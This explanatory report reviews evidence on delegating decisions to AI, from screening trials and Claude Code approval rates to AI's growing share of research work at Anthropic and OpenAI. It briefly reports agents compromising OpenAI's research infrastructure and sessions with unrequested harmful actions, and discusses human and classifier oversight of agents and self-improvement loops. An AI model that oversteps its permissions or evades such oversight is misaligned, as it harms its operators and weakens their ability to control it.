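The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings. This rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the uncertainty range runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20 per cent, so the AI procedure passed narrowly. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. Some of the additional cancers may therefore have grown too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. The trial gives strong evidence that the AI saved work without making screening worse, and weaker evidence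 that it reduced the number of dangerous cancers missed.

It also can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of pointing out suspicious areas. ScreenTrustCAD, another trial in the same review, tested a bigger transfer of authority by replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. The AI and one radiologist found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The AI and a radiologist together found slightly more cancers than the AI alone, which is a better result for people working with AI than the chest X-ray experiment produced.

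### How often people let agents act without approval

The best data on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes and runs code on a user's computer. Until August 2026, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

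Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but people who approve each step have less need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad step. Turns may also last longer when nobody has to approve anything, which leaves more time for an interruption. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to continue, so the figures don't prove that experience changed anyone's behaviour.

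Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns, or stretches of independent work by the AI, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models weren't the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

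Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex, so there was less oversight where mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether someone at the customer's company reviewed the work later. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about insurance or medicine.

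### Testing whether approval means anything

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97 per cent of Claude's requests to carry out an action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented. Users seem to have kept real authority over what Claude would try to do, and much less over the individual commands.

Anthropic tested whether people would stop a harmful command, using the kind of test that Pistillo and colleagues recommend. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. It gave the same commands to an AI classifier that blocks risky actions.

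| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the automated check alone, because the testers missed nearly everything that the check missed.

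Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless ones. Even so, the gap seems too large for carelessness alone to explain, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people got tired of clicking.

Evidence from real use also suggests, though less clearly, that the automated check is safer than manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

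On August 14 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Claude already chose which commands to run, and now another AI system, a classifier, approves them instead of the user. The user still sets the goal and can interrupt. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. A quarter of sessions had already been starting with approvals switched off, so for many users the change made little practical difference to who was in control. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

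### Fewer jobs for beginners

If organisations are handing over work on a large scale, employment figures might reflect it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI it rose by about 4 per cent, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

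Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff, and base pay changed little.

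Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's Economic Index, which records the work tasks people bring to Claude, to see whether the way people use AI matters for employment. The Index separates automating uses, in which Claude does the task for the person, from assisting uses, in which the two work on it together. The next table gives the change in employment associated with one standard deviation more of each type of use. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

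| Age of workers | More automating use | More assisting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | (+1.6%) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | (+1.0%) |
| 41–49 | (−0.8%) | +2.4% |

This is the paper's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office jobs wouldn't obviously be concentrated among young people in occupations where AI does the task itself. More recent Index data show similar results.

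Education is the biggest problem for this interpretation. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Young workers' employment differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this difference to 9 points. In a second sample, the adjustment reduces it from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically significant. But the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI could be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range.

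The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs. In the American Community Survey, a government survey, it was only 2 points and could easily be zero. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs had also boomed early in the pandemic and was already falling before ChatGPT was released. But it kept falling to well below its pre-pandemic level, so the end of the boom can't explain the whole decline. Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute much of the pattern to remote work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it persisted in the payroll records after they adjusted for remote work.

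By contrast, Yotzov and colleagues concluded in 2026, from a survey of over 5,000 executives, that AI had little effect on overall employment. The two results can be reconciled because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and in 2022 about 57 per cent of them worked in the more exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall among those exposed workers comes to about 1 per cent of all jobs, so an executive whose firm had hired two fewer graduates than usual could honestly report that AI had not changed its headcount.

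None of these employment data record who makes decisions. The payroll study doesn't observe which firms use AI, and the Economic Index classifies tasks. If a claims handler has Claude write her letters, the Index may count that as automation even though she still decides every claim. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, checkable work that used to justify hiring beginners. The fall in young people's employment is therefore better evidence that firms have delegated tasks than decisions. To study decisions, researchers would need to follow firms as they let AI decide one kind of case, office by office, much as Hoffman and colleagues did with the hiring test.

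## Which decisions in AI research are now made by AI?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI now makes many of the decisions about how to carry out research, while people still choose the questions and control the computing budget. Most of the evidence comes from these two companies, which sell the systems they assess.

### Six decisions in a research project

If a laboratory's model loses track of details in long documents, someone has to make at least six decisions before the next model can do better.

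| Decision | In the example | Who usually has the final say in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to pursue | Work on long documents before arithmetic | People |
| Which experiment to run | Train a small model on longer texts | People, but AI in some projects with a fixed goal |
| How to implement it | Write the training code and fix what breaks | Mostly AI |
| How to read the result | Decide whether a two-point gain is real or luck | People, with help from AI |
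| What to keep | Add the change to the next large model | People, though AI also reviews code |
| How to allocate compute | Give the project 500 chips for a week | People set the budgets, and agents spend within them |

The table simplifies, because a laboratory runs many projects at once and hands over more in some than in others.

### Choosing the question

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

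That fraction is a weak measure of influence, because plans are short. An agent might suggest a project in 200 tokens and then write 200,000 tokens of code for it. Planning would be 0.1 per cent of its output even if the researcher adopted the suggestion unchanged. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities is better evidence, but it mainly describes who has formal authority.

Anthropic similarly reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can work out how to solve a loosely described problem but is still much worse than people at choosing goals. It argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. That is a good reason to expect AI to contribute a lot even if it isn't very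 good at choosing problems. But somebody still has to choose what to scale up, and a wrong choice is expensive when it commits thousands of chips.

AI may be able to help with part of this choice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, this is prediction, and deciding whether a higher benchmark score is worth having still takes judgment.

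### Choosing the next experiment

AI makes more of the decisions once people have fixed the goal. In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and how to score the results. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them in experiments they designed themselves, and shared their findings with each other.

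The score measures how much the supervision closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and that the agents closed 97 per cent. If the gap ran from 60 to 80 per cent (invented figures), closing 23 per cent of it would mean reaching 64.6 per cent, and closing 97 per cent would mean reaching 79.4.

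The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, so a company can buy a lot of competent experimental work for about $22 an hour. The comparison doesn't show that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour, because the agents spent ten times as many hours on the problem, assuming each researcher worked a 40-hour week. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized production models, so their high score overstates how much of the practical problem they solved.

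Anthropic has also tested Claude on smaller choices, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Given only the work up to that point, various Claude models proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

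Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance could move either figure by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test doesn't show that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because it includes only moments when they had chosen badly. Suppose a researcher chooses well nine times in ten and a model only six times in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model still chooses well in six out of ten cases where the researcher went wrong. A model could therefore score above 60 per cent and still be a much worse researcher overall. Anthropic warns that the comparison is not like for like, and treats the result as an early signal. The judge also knew where the researcher's choice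 had led, but could only estimate where Claude's would have.

### Writing the code

People have handed over implementation to AI more completely than any other part of research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing by Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. If both figures were calculated the same way, the human share roughly halved in four months.

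The share of code that AI writes does not show how many decisions it makes, because an engineer can specify every function without writing any code. Other evidence suggests that Claude also makes many of the technical decisions. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer assigned the problem to Claude and gave it some text and access to the computers. Claude chose each test, checking one setting at a time. In about two hours, it found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

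On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May. A Claude judge counted a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A user who misses a mistake doesn't correct it, so the true rate could be lower. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same division of labour outside AI laboratories. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. An agent may be able to settle more of the details itself when someone who understands the problem gives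 it a clear goal.

At OpenAI, agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people.

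### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's September announcement of its "automated research intern" is mainly about implementation too. Some of the intern's tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people choose the tasks and can step in.

Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure comes from an AI classifier and covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Interns also need help, so these interventions are consistent with the announcement, but they mean that a successful task is often the joint work of people and AI.

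By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, so agents did about three-quarters of the total hours. This count measures how much work OpenAI has delegated, including work by agents that other agents had started. It doesn't measure how much of that work was useful, and an hour of an agent's time may produce less than an hour of a researcher's.

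*Measuring AI R&D Automation* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher, OpenAI's next goal, was "a few years away". It also cites a report by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. That is lower than Anthropic's share, but Google is much larger and has many products besides AI, so the two figures are weak evidence of which laboratory delegates more of its research. Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind but does not speak for it in his paper, writes that current models help people write code and prepare training tasks, while human direction, testing and review help determine which results are kept.

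### Reading the results and deciding what to keep

After an experiment, someone has to decide whether to believe the results. AI already draws the charts and looks for patterns across runs. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which results to trust and noticing when an approach is a dead end. At OpenAI, people decide which results to follow up.

Code is the exception, because AI now helps decide what goes into the codebase. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the company merges it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third of them is useful, but this figure doesn't show how often the reviewer objects to good code.

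Deciding what goes into the next large model is harder to delegate. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the only full test is an expensive training run. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had access to internal data and staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's work mainly by assisting researchers. It also found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the parts of training that matter most, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

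*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reaches a similar answer. Its early evidence, from a test called InnovationEval, is that AI can't. Both findings are consistent with Claude writing nine-tenths of the code, because the abilities AI lacks are mostly needed for other decisions.

### Allocating the compute

The clearest example of a decision people still make is how to use computing power, and people at OpenAI made several such decisions in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it restricted work on a model called Astra to more secure computers because of early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities.

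In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the decrease. This implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. Managers decided what the chips could not be used for, and research teams quickly found other uses for them.

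AI makes many smaller allocations within such limits. A person who sets a daily budget controls the total, but the agents decide how to use it, such as by spending computing power on a test run or on several helpers. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Each researcher in the top tenth was using more than $7,000.

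### What it means for Claude to lead a quarter of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude, rather than a person, had the main role, under human supervision. Claude could lead a project it had not chosen, and people could still stop it.

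The figure is much lower than Claude's share of the code, which would make sense if people often decide what to build and Claude then writes it. It also averages over work of very different importance. If a team made 99 small fixes and one choice about the design of the next model, Claude could lead 99 per cent of the items and have no part in the design choice, which mattered most. Giving that choice more weight would produce a very different figure for the same work.

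Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so they may be biased in Claude's favour. Suppose Claude led 10 of every 100 pieces of work in August, and the rater wrongly credited it with leading 16 of the other 90. The rater would then have reported 26 per cent. But if it had made this mistake equally often in February, it would have reported about 18 per cent even if Claude had led nothing, and February's reported figure was below 1 per cent. So if the rater and the rules stayed the same, a constant bias can't explain the rise. A bias that grew as Claude appeared in more of the records could explain some of it. The increase is therefore more believable than the exact level, and people could test both by rating a sample of the same work.

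### How a bounded improvement loop works

AI has the most freedom in research where a computer can score the result. The system proposes a change, runs it, scores it, keeps it if the score is good enough, and repeats. People decide beforehand what the system may change and what counts as better.

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This loop improves only the code. The jump from 3 to 52 came from new versions of Claude, which Anthropic had trained outside this loop.

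AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in a 2025 white paper, applies the same idea to larger problems. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores the results. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes edits. AlphaEvolve runs the edited programs, stores them with their scores and includes some of the successful ones in its next prompt to Gemini. Keeping a varied collection helps because a program that isn't the best so far may contain an idea that later proves useful.

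AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The formula for partly automated jobs implies that this calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved little more than 5 per cent.

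AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and helped to train Gemini faster, so Gemini contributed to its own development. But shorter training doesn't by itself make the next Gemini better at proposing edits. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said the feedback takes months.

AIDE, an agent from the start-up Weco, searches for better machine-learning programs in a similar way. It drafts several solutions, then repairs or improves the promising ones, building a tree of attempts. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) tested it on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. AIDE did well enough for a medal in about 9 per cent of them with GPT-4o, and in about 17 per cent with the stronger o1-preview. The search procedure was the same, so the gain came from the better language model, which AIDE did not help to make.

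A system can also apply the loop to itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own tools and working methods, and kept the versions that could still edit code. Its score on a test of real software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, the score rose less, so some of the gain came from the agent becoming better at improving agents.

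| Loop | What the AI could change | What people fixed | Did it get better at making the next improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speed test | Code that trains a small model | The goal and the correctness checks | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | The scoring program and the rest of the code | Barely, through slightly faster training of Gemini |
| AIDE | A machine-learning program | The data, the score and the search procedure | No |
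| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and working methods | The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing versions | Yes, to a limited extent |

The last row is the closest to recursive self-improvement, but the agent couldn't retrain the language model it ran on, which limited what it could gain from better tools. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys many such systems and reaches a similar conclusion. Some have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but none has been shown to improve at a reliably accelerating rate.

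A rising score is not enough to show this, because the system may just have used more computing power or learned to exploit the scoring. Sunehag points out that machine work per improvement can rise while human work falls, which speeds up progress wherever human effort was the constraint. Anthropic's project on weak supervisors fits that pattern, as the agents worked far more hours than the two researchers but needed very little human time. A fair test would give the old and new systems the same amount of computing power and the same fresh problem, then compare the successors they produce.

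### How companies could measure what they have delegated

Most of the company figures measure activity, such as code written or hours worked. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen metrics that would give a fuller picture.

| Source of the data | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare; whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; signs of misaligned behaviour; how much less compute a given performance needs each year |
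| Staff surveys | How much AI helps with each kind of task; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's output; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its compute; compute as a share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

The survey on high-stakes decisions deals most directly with who decides. Each time a company launched a large training run, divided compute between teams or released a model, the staff involved would report what AI had contributed, such as supplying the options, analysing the data or making a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. The last answer would be a sign that AI had real authority over a decision that formally belonged to people.

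A list of permissions would record which actions AI is formally allowed to take with full review, some review or none. The list and the survey work best together, because comparing them could reveal approvals that have become a formality. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the survey results with defects as well, because a rise in both would mean that AI was making more important decisions while its work was getting less reliable.

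Each measure can mislead on its own. Researchers may understate how much they relied on AI to protect their reputations. Time-tracking software can record that someone spent an hour reviewing AI's work, but not how hard they were thinking. The number of researchers is also ambiguous, because it could fall as AI replaces some of them, or stay high until just before full automation if all other work must wait for the decisions they still make.

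Companies have begun to publish some of this. Anthropic's September measurements cover AI's share of the work, how its agents are overseen and how it divides its compute. A November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how researchers divide their time and how the company's use of agents compares with its spending on labour. OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

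The most informative data are often the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues expect companies to resist publishing how they make high-stakes decisions, because this would reveal their strategy. They suggest reporting the information to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. METR's assessment supports this expectation. Anthropic let METR publish METR's main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic now plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

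## How much has AI sped up AI development?

The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI caused most of the increase. Other figures are much higher. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, and some of its staff estimate their own gain at twelve times. These numbers measure different things, and a large gain in one can have little effect on another.

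### From a faster task to a better model

AI can make one task faster, raise a researcher's total output, or make models improve faster. In a hypothetical example, a researcher spends a tenth of her week drawing charts, and AI makes that task 50 times faster. By the formula for partly automated jobs, her total output rises by only 11 per cent, because the rest of her work takes as long as before.

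She also needs computing power to test her ideas. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, quotes a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress means getting more capability from the same training compute. Doubling labour here means everyone works twice as fast, which helps more than hiring twice as many people. If every researcher works 11 per cent faster and the company adds no chips for experiments, software progress speeds up by 6 per cent.

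Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power each year. If software accounts for half of the improvement and training compute keeps growing at the same rate as before, models improve only 3 per cent faster, even though the charts show a fiftyfold gain.

### The developer trials

The best-known measurement of AI's effect on single tasks is a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

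The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about today's agents. Its finding that people can badly misjudge their own speed is still relevant.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

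METR believes the real gain was larger than its trial measured, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

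Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time to nine hours each for eight of them and to two hours each for the other two, which saves 24 per cent of the total time. If the developer kept those two tasks out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of only 10 per cent.

Agents also made it harder to record the time spent on each task, because developers worked on something else while they waited. METR calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and is redesigning the study. Options for the new design include shorter, better-paid experiments and tasks that METR chooses itself.

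Studying records of real work is easier than running trials. METR (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long tasks from 5,305 Claude Code sessions, run by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These are upper bounds on productivity gains, since people give an agent jobs they would never have done by hand. They also cover only the tasks for which staff used Claude Code.

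### What people report about their own work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three versions of a question, and the median respondent said they produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on the version.

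How much AI speeds up a task can differ from how much value it adds, because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build an interactive chart in one hour, and building it by hand would have taken her 20. She is 20 times faster at that task. But if she would have been willing to spend at most two hours on the chart, using the agent gains her the equivalent of one hour.

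Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. There are several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and it is confident that both overstated the gain.

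Anthropic's staff reported more, with a median answer of 4 times in the company's own March 2026 survey, according to Kwa. If they overestimated by the same proportion as the developers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times, though people now have far more experience working with AI. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse answers and how it framed the question.

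A fourfold gain for researchers could also speed up model improvement by much less. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would be 2.1 times as fast. If software supplies half of all improvement, models would improve about 1.6 times as fast. In April, Anthropic itself said that AI's effect on its overall pace was "well short of" a doubling.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

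Kwa estimated what the figure implies for research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In his simplest model, code and other work matter equally, so eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the research.

That answer hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, such as thinking about results, because researchers can move their time between coding and that other work. In the table, the elasticity of substitution describes how well code replaces other work, and it is low when code is a poor replacement.

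| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster an hour of coding must be | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor replacement for the other things research needs, researchers code less and spend the time on whatever is now holding them up. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code. The two effects nearly cancel out.

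The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by 1.8 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Kwa then adjusts for AI helping less with high-stakes code and estimates a researcher uplift (output with AI divided by output without it) between 1.8 and 2.1.

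Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for viewing long agent runs and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. People may write more code because it has become fun.

But AI probably helps with more than coding. If it also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. By the same steps as before, his estimate would mean that software progress is 1.7 times as fast and model improvement about 1.3 times as fast.

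Epoch AI found similar evidence from OpenAI by studying 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8 per cent of their working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. A person can't do that much alone in a day, so some engineers are getting a lot of help from AI on some days.

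But on three-quarters of the days, the output was worth less than 12 hours. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The AI judges also disagreed about the number of hours. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

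Code and surveys measure what goes into research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the models themselves were improving faster. It published the results on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

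The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores on the index rose before and after October 2025.

| How METR measured it | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Across other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
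| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, making in one year the progress that would previously have taken nearly two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty within one method. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects the overall uncertainty because it includes how much the estimate depends on the choice of method.

The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores deserve less weight.

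Recent unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR saw these models' scores but neither requested nor received access to the models.

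Benchmarks measure only some of what makes a model useful. Many of the benchmarks Anthropic uses are close to saturated: the best models score near the maximum, so comparisons between them depend mostly on the few questions they still miss. Well-specified tasks also leave out much of real work. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests on a popular coding benchmark. A rise in test scores could therefore overstate the rise in usable work.

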